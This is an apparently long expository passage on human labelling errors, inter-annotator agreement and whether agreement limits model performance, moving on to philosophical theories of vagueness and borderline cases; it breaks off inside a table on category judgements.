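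In Reidsma and Carletta's study, the simulated labeller who overused one label falls between A and B. The network's scores were too high because it got credit for repeating the labeller's mistake on test items that had the same mistake. Real labellers can have such habits. For example, "yeah" in a conversation can mean agreement or just that someone is listening, and a labeller may lean towards one reading.

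Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in the items on which two labellers disagree. If one person keeps marking rhetorical questions as yes/no questions and the other labels them correctly, the same pair of labels will keep turning up. The test needs at least three possible labels, because with only two, people who disagree always give opposite labels. It also misses any mistake that both people make, since they agree on those items.

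### Human mistakes in image labels

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared real labelling mistakes with artificial ones. They paid workers on an online marketplace to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image, and treated the dataset's official labels as correct. About 18% of the workers' labels were wrong, as were 9% of the majority labels. If the mistakes had been independent and equally likely to fall on any wrong class, only about 6% of the majority labels would have been wrong.

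Workers also shared mistakes more often than chance would predict. The published figures imply that all three gave the same wrong label to about 0.5% of the images, or roughly 240. Independent, evenly spread mistakes would have produced three or four such images. The workers often confused classes that look alike, such as trucks and cars. The mistakes also depended on the image itself. When Wei and colleagues grouped images of the same class by appearance, the groups had clearly different patterns of error.

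Wei and colleagues then made artificial labels with the same rates of confusion between classes, but with the mistakes falling on random images within each class. A standard network trained on the majority labels was about 4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the matching artificial labels. The gap grew to 9 points for a deliberately bad set of labels, which used a wrong answer whenever at least one of the three workers had given one. They attribute the gap to misleading images. People tend to mislabel these, and a network can learn what the images have in common.

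The training method also matters. DivideMix, which detects likely wrong labels during training and handles them separately, did almost equally well with human and artificial mistakes. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, the gap between the two kinds of mistake was only 1.2 points for the standard network.

Even the deliberately bad labels contained a good deal of signal. Zhu and colleagues took a network that had learned to represent images without any labels and trained a simple classifier on top of it, with no correction for noise. With 40% of the training labels wrong, the classifier labelled 95.7% of new images correctly, compared with 98.7% with the majority labels. By comparing classifiers trained on clean and noisy labels, they estimated that the signal was zero for at most 4% of the images. The floor was therefore probably about a tenth of the 40% label error rate, because correct labels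 on similar images outweighed most of the mistakes.

Among CIFAR-100's hundred classes, the most common label for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong, so a model that fits the labels will tend to misname them. But some of the apparent mistakes were reasonable. When a photograph showed a man holding a flatfish, workers often chose "man", although the official label was "flatfish".

### Items, labellers and their interaction

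Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the variation in labels among several sources. They borrow from the theory of psychological tests, which separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person who answers it. In the version with one correct answer per item,

labelling error = difficulty of the item + habits of the labeller + momentary lapses

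A fact-checking example in the paper illustrates this. Two labellers may both struggle with an ambiguous claim that a study proves coffee cures depression. The one without medical knowledge may repeatedly get a claim about vitamin D wrong when the other doesn't, and a tired labeller may make a one-off mistake about whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is. A second version of the framework adds an interaction between labeller and item, for cases where people have their own stable readings of an item. For instance, two people might consistently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive.

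Chew and colleagues applied the framework to 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their answers. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

Whether error rates varied more between items or between labellers depended on the definition of error. When an error was a departure from the consensus, items varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds against 0.30 for labellers. When an error was an answer the labeller later rejected, the standard deviation was 1.19 for labellers and only 0.05 for items, so some people were much more likely than others to reject their earlier answers, whatever the item.

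For the reviews of everyone's answers, the model divided variation among four sources. About 49% came from how strict the reviewer was, 40% from the item, 10% from the pairing of labeller and reviewer, and only 1% from the labeller alone. Because some pairs approved each other's answers more often than the reviewers' strictness would explain, Chew and colleagues conclude that stable personal readings fit this task better than a single truth does.

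That conclusion is tentative because, with only four people, one unusual reviewer could change the figures considerably. Chew and colleagues also note that two people might approve each other's answers because they share a bad shortcut, such as relying on how many words the sentences have in common. Neither definition of error can expose a mistake that everyone makes, because it counts as correct when the consensus is the standard, and people who review their own work may approve it again.

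### Checking labels against outcomes

Agreement scores can't detect mistakes that all labellers share, because the scores are calculated from labels alone. If every labeller in a balanced dataset switched to the wrong answer on the same items, half of which they had labelled yes and half no, percent agreement, kappa and alpha would not change. Detecting these mistakes requires evidence other than the labels.

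Eye screening provides evidence that graders can agree closely and still miss cases. Diabetes can cause macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that damages sight. Screening programmes usually look for it in ordinary photographs of the retina, but a three-dimensional scan can measure the swelling directly. In *Diabetic retinopathy screening in a high-latitude rural population of Northern Norway*, Krogh, Agledahl and colleagues (2026) had an ophthalmologist and either a nurse or an optometrist independently grade photographs from 300 patients. The two gradings matched for 292 patients, with a weighted kappa of 0.91. The ophthalmologist found edema in 37 patients when examining the scans, but only about 26 of them had been identified from the photographs.

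The graders used the same rule as well as the same photographs. They could not see swelling (edema) in a flat image, so they looked for fatty deposits called hard exudates, which often accompany it. Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, cite a study in which a third of the eyes with edema showed no such signs in photographs. In another, only 42% of patients with the deposits had edema. Two graders who followed the rule perfectly would always agree, and they would make the same mistakes. Training graders to follow it more closely would raise their agreement but would not help them find the patients it misses.

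Varadarajan and colleagues also found that the photographs contained more information than the specialists used. They trained a network on about 6,000 photographs from a clinic in Thailand, with labels taken from scans of the same eyes, and compared it with three retinal specialists on about 1,000 other photographs. The network made its predictions from the photographs alone.

| | Three specialists | Network trained on scan labels |
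|---|---|---|
| Eyes with edema correctly identified | 82–85% | 85% |
| Eyes without edema correctly cleared | 45–50% | 80% |
| Kappa with the scan result | 0.21–0.24 | 0.57 |

The specialists wrongly flagged at least half of the healthy eyes. Similar error rates don't prove that they flagged the same eyes, but a shared reliance on visible deposits would explain much of the pattern. A network trained on the specialists' labels would probably have learned the same mistakes. In a second group of patients, from the US, the network again cleared a larger share of healthy eyes than human graders did (91% against 79%) and found about the same share of diseased eyes.

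When outcomes are available, checking a few labels can expose a common mistake. In dataset B, comparing 20 randomly chosen labels with the truth would reveal at least one error about 99% of the time. Rare mistakes require larger samples. Someone would have to check about 620 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images to have a 95% chance of finding one that all three workers mislabelled in the same way. Hospitals can order a scan to check a label, but moderators have no comparable test for whether a comment is offensive.

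## Whether agreement among people limits what a model can reach

When nobody can check labels against the truth, researchers often treat agreement between labellers as the highest score a model could reach. If people match one another on 75% of items, a model that matches them on 75% seems to have no room to improve. This belief can lead researchers to spend money on new tests. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, describe a team that collected labels for a new word similarity test because it thought models had reached the ceiling on existing ones.

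Among the statements that Boguslav and Cohen collected, Resnik and Lin wrote that agreement among people limits our ability to measure a system's performance, while Ormandjieva and colleagues made the stronger claim that it is an upper bound on the accuracy of any classifier. Simple arithmetic shows that the stronger claim is false.

### How a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

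In the earlier example, labellers who were each right 70% of the time agreed with each other on 58% of items, but a perfect model agreed with each of them on 70%. The model agreed with each labeller more often than another labeller did because it added no mistakes of its own.

The same holds when nobody is mistaken and people just have different opinions. Let p1, p2 and so on be the shares of the population who would give each label to an item, and let p_max be the largest share. Two people drawn at random agree with probability p1² + p2² + …, while a model that gives the most popular label agrees with a random person with probability p_max. No share is larger than p_max, so:

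p1² + p2² + … ≤ p_max (p1 + p2 + …) = p_max

The model therefore agrees with people at least as often as they agree with each other. This makes agreement between people a lower limit on the best possible score, not an upper limit as claimed.

Real systems have also scored higher than the agreement between their human labellers, which is supposed to be the limit. Boguslav and Cohen found six papers that reported 20 such systems, on tasks that included finding medical terms in clinical notes, spotting heart attacks in health records and detecting lies in trials. The median agreement between labellers was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836. Most of the scores were F1, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds.

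This comparison is a bit uneven, because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance and F1 does not. Boguslav and Cohen reply that chance hardly matters when the task is to mark phrases in a text, since there are so many phrases that nobody would mark. That argument doesn't apply to yes-or-no tasks such as lie detection.

Richie and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating labellers and using the same measure for people and model. Each simulated item had a single feature x, drawn from a bell curve, and each of two labellers answered yes with probability 1/(1 + e^−x). Both labelled the same 100 test items, and each labelled half of 1,000 training items. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) then learned from the combined training labels. Over 100 runs, the average kappa was 0.16 between the two labellers and about 0.35 between the model and the labellers. The corresponding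 F1 scores were 0.58 and 0.67.

They then made the simulation more realistic by giving the labellers different thresholds for saying yes, making them more consistent, and letting them use a second feature that the model couldn't see. When the model always chose the label it considered more likely, it beat the labellers' agreement with each other in 26 of 27 combinations of settings. It lost only when the labellers had the same threshold, were very consistent and relied heavily on the hidden feature. Different thresholds increased the model's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each labeller than the labellers were to each other.

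Richie and colleagues suspect that the belief that human agreement limits model performance lasted because older models usually lacked something that people used, and so fell short of human agreement anyway. Agreement also predicts performance to some extent. The two had a correlation of 0.48 across the runs of their first simulation, which could easily be mistaken for a limit on the scores.

### The limit that does exist

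If a model is scored against the label given by a randomly chosen labeller, its lowest possible expected error on an item is 1 − p_max, where p_max is the share of labellers who chose the most popular label. When labellers split 70–30, this is 30%. The average over all items is the lowest expected error any model can achieve on the dataset, given only the items.

The agreement rate alone doesn't determine the best score a model can reach. Suppose two random labellers agree on 58% of items. If every item splits people 70–30, the best possible score is 70%. If people are unanimous on 16% of items and evenly split on the other 84%, two random labellers still agree on 58% (0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5), but the best possible score is 58%.

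A model given the labeller's identity can do better, because it can learn that person's habits. But *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that such models still do worse on people who disagree more with everyone else. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement went with a rise of just over 0.02 in normalized squared error. The number of items a person had labelled was a much poorer predictor of error.

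People's uncertainty can also overstate how uncertain the correct answer is. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes asking many people to label each item and estimating the lowest possible error from the share who choose each label. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies this method to CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with about 50 labels per image. For telling animals from other objects, the estimated minimum was higher than the 0.05% error of an existing network.

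No model can beat a true limit except by luck, so the estimate was wrong. Ushio and colleagues attribute the error to how people labelled the images. The CIFAR-10H labellers saw pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the official labels came mainly from the search terms used to find the full-sized pictures. The labellers' doubts reflected what they could make out in a tiny image, and the network could extract more information from it.

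### A different limit for each test

On items that split 70–30, the best possible result depends on what the model has to match:

| Test | Best possible result |
|---|---|
| One randomly drawn labeller | 70% |
| Majority of three labellers | 78% |
| Majority of eleven labellers | 92% |
| Majority of the whole population | 100% |
| Label distribution | An exact match |
| Independent truth | Up to 100%, if the item's content settles the answer |

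A larger panel raises the limit even though neither the model nor anyone's opinion has changed. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue that this makes majority votes misleading when there is no objective answer. They recommend scoring the model against one labeller at a time and averaging the scores.

Scoring models against majority votes can even rank them in the wrong order. Suppose that 60% of comments split people 55–45 and the other 40% split them 95–5. Model A gives the popular answer on the close cases and the unpopular answer on the clear ones, while model B does the reverse. Scored against the majority answers of the whole population, A gets 60% and B gets 40%. But a randomly chosen person agrees with A only 35% of the time and with B 65%, because A is wrong about the comments on which nearly everyone agrees.

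If the model has to match the distribution of people's labels, disagreement doesn't limit how well it can do, because a prediction of 0.7 can be exactly right. Cross-entropy, the usual score, can hide this. It penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each label that people chose, so even a perfect model averages 0.88 bits on an item where people split 70–30 and 1 bit on an even split, compared with zero on a unanimous item. A model should therefore be judged by how far its score is above a perfect model's.

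When the right answer doesn't depend on people's judgments, a model is limited instead by how much the item reveals about that answer. The network that learned from eye scans could clear more healthy eyes than specialists did because the photographs contained information that the specialists weren't using. But people's labels are a poor substitute for the truth when testing such a model. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, 90% of the labels are right, so a perfect model scores 90% against them. A model that is right only 80% of the time can get the same score if it repeats all the labellers' mistakes and adds an equal number of its own.

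Resnick and colleagues also suggest comparing a model with panels of people instead of with a ceiling. They define a model's "rater equivalence" as the size of the smallest panel whose combined judgment beats the model. A model that scores better than a panel of two but worse than a panel of three would have a rater equivalence of about three.

### Why three labels per item are too few

Many datasets have only about three labels per item, too few to estimate the lowest error a model could achieve. If 70% of people would give an item one label and 30% the other, three labellers will all agree 37% of the time, which suggests a minimum error of zero. Otherwise they split two to one, which suggests a minimum error of one third. The average estimate is 0.63 × 1/3, or 21%, although the real minimum is 30%.

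Collecting more items doesn't solve the problem. The two datasets with 58% agreement show this, assuming that yes and no are equally common in both.

| | Every item splits 70–30 | 16% unanimous, 84% evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Three labellers unanimous | 37% of items | 37% of items |
| Minimum error estimated from their shares | 21% | 21% |
| Real minimum error | 30% | 42% |
| Five labellers unanimous | 17% of items | 21% of items |

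With three labels per item, the two datasets look the same however many items they contain. Five labels would start to tell them apart.

Ushio and colleagues prove that using the observed shares in this way never overestimates the minimum error on average, provided that the labels come from the right population. With m labels per item, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m if people clearly favour one answer, but only in proportion to 1/√m near an even split. The items that contribute most to the minimum error therefore also need the most labels.

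### Estimates for emotion labels

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how much the estimated minimum error can depend on the method used. It uses GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 online comments with an average of 3.4 labellers each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the minimum error against a random labeller was 0.258 when calculated from the observed label shares and 0.391 when estimated with a Bayesian method designed for small samples. A widely used classifier had an error of 0.388, which leaves a lot of room to improve under the first estimate and none under the second.

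The true minimum error probably lies between the two estimates. Inoshita tested the methods on simulated data with seven classes and a known minimum error of 0.261. With three labels per item, the estimate from the observed shares was 0.072 too low on average, and the Bayesian estimate was 0.064 too high. With five labels, these gaps shrank to 0.044 and 0.040. Another method, which learns typical patterns of disagreement from the whole dataset, was almost exactly right, but the simulated data came from the kind of distribution it assumes.

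Inoshita estimated the unavoidable error from some labellers' votes and measured the classifier's error against the other labellers' votes, so that the same accidental votes wouldn't affect both figures. Depending on the method, estimates of the unavoidable error ranged from 38% to 103% of the classifier's error. The true share can't exceed 100%, so the highest estimates must be too high or the comparison flawed.

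Inoshita concludes that at least about 33% of this classifier's error is irreducible. This is based on the most cautious estimate, which uses the observed shares and removes disagreement that looks like careless labelling. Its lowest result across different settings was about 34%. These percentages are shares of the classifier's error, not minimum error rates for every model. In the standard setting, the cautious estimate implies a minimum error of about 15%, compared with the classifier's 39%. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, had an error of 53%, and the same minimum made up about 29% of that.

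The figure also applies only to these labellers, instructions and classes, and to models given nothing but the text. A model given more information about the writer or the conversation might do better.

Careless labelling seems to explain part of the disagreement in other tasks too. Removing it lowered Inoshita's estimate of the minimum error by about a third for irony, to 0.139, and by about a fifth for offensiveness, to 0.137. With so few labels, however, the method tends to remove too much. In one simulation based on GoEmotions, it estimated a noise rate of 0.375 when the true rate was 0.212.

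### Separating stable opinions from inconsistency

A company that removes comments may want to know how many people will disagree with its decisions. Counting every label as an opinion exaggerates the disagreement, because people also label the same item inconsistently. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to recover each person's "primary label", the answer they would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

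Let f be the probability that someone gives a different answer from their primary one. In a yes-or-no task, two answers from the same person differ if exactly one of them is a departure, so the rate of self-contradiction is

r = 2f(1 − f)

In one group of divided comments from a large toxicity dataset, r was 0.291, which gives an f of about 0.18. The method then corrects for random flips. If 60% of the labels on a comment are "toxic", the estimated share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is (0.6 − f)/(1 − 2f), or about 65%, so most of the disagreement remains after the correction.

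Few people label the same item twice, so Gordon and colleagues pool the repeated labels from items with similar levels of disagreement. If a dataset has no repeated labels, they estimate f from patterns in different people's labels.

They then scored an imaginary model that always gives the majority label. It would get a perfect score on an ordinary test, but not against individual people:

| Task | Score against raw labels | Score against estimated primary labels |
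|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ROC AUC) | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in small photographs (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% |

ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. A real toxicity model scored 0.973 on the ordinary test but only 0.726 against the estimated primary labels. It had learned the majority's view quite well, but many people disagreed with that view. For adult content, almost none of the disagreement came from people answering inconsistently, so asking the same people again would hardly have reduced it.

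Gordon and colleagues describe the imaginary model's scores as the highest possible. That is true of accuracy if a model must give everyone the same answer, but not of ROC AUC. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could have a higher ROC AUC, because the imaginary model treats a comment that 51% of people find toxic the same as one that everyone finds toxic.

The correction is also only partial. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 577 comments that at least one person had labelled three or more times, taking each person's most common answer as their primary label. It brought the accuracy score 27% closer to the score measured against those primary labels, and ROC AUC about 36% closer. The correction may underrate models, since someone who wavers over a comment might accept either decision.

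### Certifying that a model is better than people

If a task has a right answer, the two bounds in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, calculated from agreement alone, can show that a model is more accurate than the average labeller.

The upper bound on the labellers' accuracy assumes that one labeller being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. Two labellers with accuracy a are then both right at least a² of the time, and they agree whenever both are right, so a can't exceed the square root of their agreement rate. If they agree on 58% of items, for example, their accuracy is at most about 76%.

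The lower bound on the model's accuracy is its agreement with a reference label, usually the majority vote. This bound holds if, when the reference is wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as to make the same mistake. If the labellers are 70% accurate, a perfect model agrees with a majority of three on 78% of items. This exceeds the 76% upper bound on the average labeller's accuracy, so it shows that the model is better than the average labeller. A perfect model would agree with a single labeller on only 70% of items, which is too low to show this.

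The paper applies a version of this test to published results for language models that are now several years old:

| Task | Upper bound for the average labeller | Best model's lower bound | Confidence that the model is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.9% | 91.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 93.9% | 97.1% | 62% |
| Five levels of sentiment | 66.0% | 59.1% | Not certified |

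The confidence for positive or negative sentiment is low partly because that test had only 1,821 items, compared with 10,000 for the sentence task.

Shared mistakes can make the lower bound too high. In dataset B, whose labellers were unanimous even when they were wrong, a model that copied them would have a "lower bound" of 100% but a real accuracy of 80%. The paper reports that its assumptions held when ten workers judged which colour or shape was most common in an image, and it recommends collecting some true labels to check the assumptions on other tasks. True labels are hard to collect for the sentence task, where Chew and colleagues found that stable personal readings fit the labels better than a single truth did. If they are right, the result for that task shows only that the model matches the majority more reliably than a typical labeller does.

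## Borderline cases and theories of vagueness

Some questions seem to stay open even for someone who knows all the facts. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* (Dorr 2003) gives the example of a glass that is two-thirds full. We don't want to say that it is "pretty full", or that it isn't, and learning more about the glass would not help. By contrast, we are reluctant to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy because we don't know. Labellers who had to answer yes or no about the glass would probably disagree, and it is unclear what a model trained on their answers could get right or wrong.

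Words with borderline cases like this one are vague. Vagueness is easy to confuse with ambiguity, which is having several meanings, and with generality, which is covering many different things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out, "child" has all three features. It can mean someone's offspring or a young person, it covers both boys and girls, and in the sense of a young person it has no clear upper age limit. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, separates the three with invented meanings of "nice" for whole numbers:

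- **Vague:** a number is nice if it is above 15 and not nice if it is below 13. The definition leaves 13, 14 and 15 open.
- **Ambiguous:** "nice" has two separate definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", so 15 is nice in only one sense.
- **General:** a number is nice if it is above 15, and otherwise not. The word covers infinitely many numbers, but there is no doubt about any of them.

Choosing one of the two definitions settles what the ambiguous word means, but the vague word's definition leaves 14 undecided, so someone has to extend it.

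### The sorites paradox

Vague words lead to a paradox known as the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Fine gives a version about baldness that goes back to the ancient Greek philosopher Eubulides. The same argument works for height:

1. A man who is 200 cm tall is tall.
2. If a man of a given height is tall, a man 1 mm shorter is also tall.
3. So a man who is 150 cm tall is tall.

Applying the second step 500 times leads from 200 cm to 150 cm. The starting point is true, the conclusion is false and the reasoning is valid, so the second step seems to be false. But in classical logic, rejecting it means accepting that some tall man is 1 mm taller than a man who isn't tall.

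Holliday (2024), in *Vagueness and the Connectives*, describes three things we want to say about "young" that can't all be true in classical logic: that a person who has lived for one second is young, that a person who has lived for three billion seconds (about 95 years) isn't, and that youth doesn't end at any particular second.

A model that answers yes or no for every height must violate the second step at some height. Whether that is a mistake depends on what vagueness is, and philosophers have proposed four main theories of it. We first discuss what we can learn from labels about a vague word whichever theory is right.

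### Learning "tall" from a split

Suppose each labeller has a personal cut-off for calling a man tall, and these cut-offs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 4 cm. The share of labellers who call a man of height h tall is the share whose cut-offs are below h:

share who say "tall" = Φ((h − 180)/4)

Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations from its mean. The share is 16% at 176 cm, 50% at 180, 84% at 184 and about 98% at 188.

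A learner who sees only these shares can work out both the average cut-off and how much the cut-offs vary. A share of 16% means that the height is one standard deviation below the mean cut-off, 50% puts it at the mean, and 84% puts it one standard deviation above. Plotted against height, these values (−1, 0 and 1) form a straight line that crosses zero at 180 cm, the mean, and rises by one every 4 cm, the standard deviation. Probit regression, a standard method, can fit this line from individual yes-or-no answers.

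Now suppose the learner gets 1,000 labels, each from a different person, for men whose heights are spread evenly over either a wide or a narrow range:

| | 160 to 200 cm | 176 to 184 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two labellers | 89% | 59% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Best possible score against one labeller | 92% | 68% |
| Standard error of the estimated mean cut-off | 0.30 cm | 0.17 cm |
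| Standard error of the estimated spread | 0.27 cm | 0.31 cm |

The labellers agree much less often in the narrow range, yet the learner locates their average cut-off more accurately. Nearly everyone calls a 200 cm man tall, so labels for him carry almost no information about where the cut-offs are. Labels for borderline cases carry the most, so low agreement about a vague word can mean that the sample contains the most informative examples.

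The example assumes that labellers' cut-offs follow a bell curve. If labellers formed two camps, with cut-offs near 175 and 185 cm, the fitted average would be a cut-off that hardly anyone used. With one label per person, the data would also look the same whether labellers had different fixed cut-offs or all varied around the same average of 180 cm from one occasion to the next.

### A sharp line that nobody can find

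According to epistemicism, "tall" has an exact cut-off, and a case is borderline when we can't know which side of it someone is on. Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, calls this unavoidable ignorance "of a special sort". The cut-off depends on how people use the word, and slight differences in use would move it without any speaker noticing. Someone who says that a man just above the cut-off is tall is therefore right by luck, and doesn't know that he is tall, because they could easily have been wrong. In his *Précis of "Vagueness"*, Williamson argues that this view keeps classical logic and the ordinary principles of truth, which its rivals have to change.

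Many people find it incredible that our loose use of "tall" could set a boundary precise to the millimetre. The Stanford Encyclopedia says it sounds comical to worry that one crossed the threshold of old age between one's sixtieth and sixty-first birthdays, as if competent speakers knew that no such threshold exists. Epistemicists reply that meaning doesn't have to come from anyone's decision. Williamson compares the threshold to the weather in the distant future, which depends on too many small causes for anyone to predict.

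This theory is the hardest test for a learner, because it may be impossible to find the true cut-off from the labels. Suppose the true cut-off for "tall" is 181.5 cm, but the labellers' cut-offs average 180 cm. A model that learns this average from plenty of labels will wrongly call men between the two heights tall. Most labellers make the same mistake, so Zhu and colleagues would count the signal for these men as zero, and more labels won't help.

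But people make even more mistakes than the model. If men's heights have a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the model misclassifies about 6% of men and the average labeller about 14%, because each labeller's own cut-off may be well away from 180 cm. If the true cut-off were 186 cm, the figures would be 18% and 21%. So if epistemicism is true, a model may never find the exact line, but it can still be more accurate than most of its labellers. Their disagreement would also not be evidence that there is no correct line to learn, since there would be a right answer for every man.

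### True wherever the line goes

Fine proposed a different theory, supervaluationism, in his 1975 paper. On this theory, a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If the acceptable cut-offs for "tall" run from 172 to 188 cm, then "he is tall" is true of a man of 190 cm, false of a man of 170 cm, and neither true nor false of a man of 180 cm.

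It is still true that the man of 180 cm is either tall or not tall, since every cut-off puts him on one side or the other. The second step of the sorites is false, because on every cut-off some man in the series is tall and the next is not. Which man that is depends on the cut-off, so it is true that there is a last tall man in the series but not true of any particular man that he is the last.

Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, objects that if there is a last tall man, there should be an answer to which man he is. She also argues that Fine doesn't explain why the second step seems so convincing. Fine defends his view by comparing vagueness with ambiguity. If John went to a river bank but not to a money bank, "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true in both senses of "bank", though neither half is true in both. Fine suggests that the second step seems convincing because any particular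 breaking point seems arbitrary, as with the number of straws that breaks a camel's back. Graff answers that we don't conclude from this that no straw will break it. Fine has since developed another logic, which Holliday examines. It makes the three claims about "young" consistent by giving up the principle that every statement is either true or not true.

For a supervaluationist, the learner has to sort people into tall, not tall and neither. The obvious way to teach this is to give labellers a third option. In *Concepts in human adults*, the psychologist James Hampton tested whether people use such an option consistently. One group answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a tomato a fruit?" Another could also choose "not definitely sure". Both groups repeated the task two weeks later. If people recognized a fixed set of borderline cases, the second group should have been more consistent,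 but in two studies the groups were equally inconsistent.

The edges of the borderline region seem to be vague too, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Some people may not see a borderline region at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. This makes the three-way division harder to teach with a third label, but not unlearnable. The model has to learn two vague edges instead of one, and it can fit a curve to each.

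### Truth by degrees

According to degree theories, a statement can be partly true. "He is tall" might have a truth value of 0 for a man of 165 cm, 0.5 at 180 cm and 1 at 195 cm. This gives a neat answer to the sorites. If the degree of truth follows the curve from the "tall" example, going from 188 to 172 cm in steps of 1 mm lowers the truth value by about 0.95 in total, but no single step lowers it by more than 0.01, which is why each step seems acceptable.

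Some critics object that degree theorists replace a single artificial line with infinitely many, such as the line between statements that are more than 0.32 true and those that are less. Degree theorists can reply that their numbers are a model, much as a many-sided polygon can model a circle.

Fine's objection about combined statements is harder to answer. A blob can be on the border between pink and red and also be a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" then seems partly true, but "the blob is pink and red" is plainly false, because the two colours exclude each other. Under the usual rule, an "and" statement is as true as the less true of its two parts. If "pink", "red" and "small" each apply to degree 0.5, both combined statements get 0.5.

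A learner can avoid this problem by learning from labels for the whole phrase. If each labeller draws one line between pink and red, half will call the blob pink, half will call it red, and none will call it both. Each labeller's line then works like one of Fine's ways of making the words precise.

Real labellers are less logical than this. Hampton reports in *How do people use and appraise concepts?* that 54% of one group agreed that an elevator is a vehicle, but 80% of another group from the same population agreed that it is "a machine that is a vehicle". Half of one group said that a mushroom is either a fruit or a vegetable, although in another group only 10% called it a vegetable and nobody called it a fruit. Hampton's explanation is that people merge the typical features of the two concepts and judge how well the item fits the result. A model therefore can't use Fine's method or the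 degree theorists' rule to work out how people use such phrases from how they use the single words.

The graded function is a natural target for a learner, but yes-or-no labels don't always supply it. Everyone might think that "tall" applies to a man of 184 cm to degree 0.8 and therefore answer yes, so the share who say "tall" would be 100%. To learn degrees of truth, a model may need ratings instead of yes-or-no answers.

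### Lines that move with context

Contextualists hold that the line moves as the conversation or task changes. Someone comparing two men who differ in height by 1 mm treats them alike, so the line is never between the two men being compared. This makes every instance of the second step seem true, even though they can't all be true.

The philosopher Diana Raffman predicted that people who switch categories partway through a series, for example from blue to green, would then stick with the new category. If they went back through the series, they would call some color patches green that they had earlier called blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she and two psychologists confirmed this in an experiment.

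In Graff's version, the line depends on what people care about. She imagines Smith, who wants to make a cup of coffee. If a certain number of coffee grains is enough, one fewer seems enough too. But if he wants to tip a finely balanced scale, a single grain could matter, and the same claim is no longer tempting. Graff analyses "expensive" as costing significantly more than the norm, where our interests determine which differences are significant.

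Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticizes both kinds of theory. He rewrites the sorites argument so that the vague word occurs only once: if that man is tall, then the next one is too, and if he is, then the next one is too, and so on. The word "too" carries the first meaning of "tall" through the whole series, so the meaning cannot shift, but the paradox remains. Raffman (2005), in *How to understand contextualism about vagueness*, defends contextualism against him. One possible reply is that vague words are only similar to words like "tomorrow", whose reference changes with the day, and that their meaning may shift in some other way.

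A model can learn a concept whose boundary shifts with context if it has information about that context. Suppose half the labellers judge whether a man is tall compared with men in general, with a cut-off of 180 cm, and half compare him with professional basketball players, with a cut-off of 200 cm. They will split evenly over a man of 190 cm. If the data record which comparison group each labeller used, the labels no longer conflict. Otherwise, the model is trained on a 50–50 split that nothing in the data explains. A labeller's answer may also depend on the previous item, as in Raffman's experiment. Shuffling the items keeps these order effects from pushing all the labels in the same direction.

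*A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) models how the meaning of phrases like "just" shifts with the event being described. "I just brushed my teeth" suggests minutes, while "I just celebrated my birthday" can mean days. The data were 16,800 ratings of how well "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago" applied to six kinds of event at different distances in the past. Fitting a separate function to every pair of phrase and event took 24 functions. A second model, with one function for each phrase and one for each event, needed only ten and predicted the ratings equally well.

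On a scale from 0 to 1, both models' predictions were off by 0.20 on average. Kenneweg and colleagues compared the predictions with individual ratings, so this error includes the raters' disagreement with each other. Both were small statistical models, not language models, but the result suggests that people's use of a vague word can shift with context in a regular way.

### How people use everyday concepts

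Psychologists have found that people disagree about borderline cases of ordinary nouns as well, and that they sometimes change their minds. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, asked 30 people whether various things belonged to various categories, and asked them again a month later. Everyone agreed that cancer is a disease and that happiness isn't. But there were close splits on other questions:

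| Question | Yes | No | Changed their answer a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a stroke a disease? | 16 | 14 | 11 |
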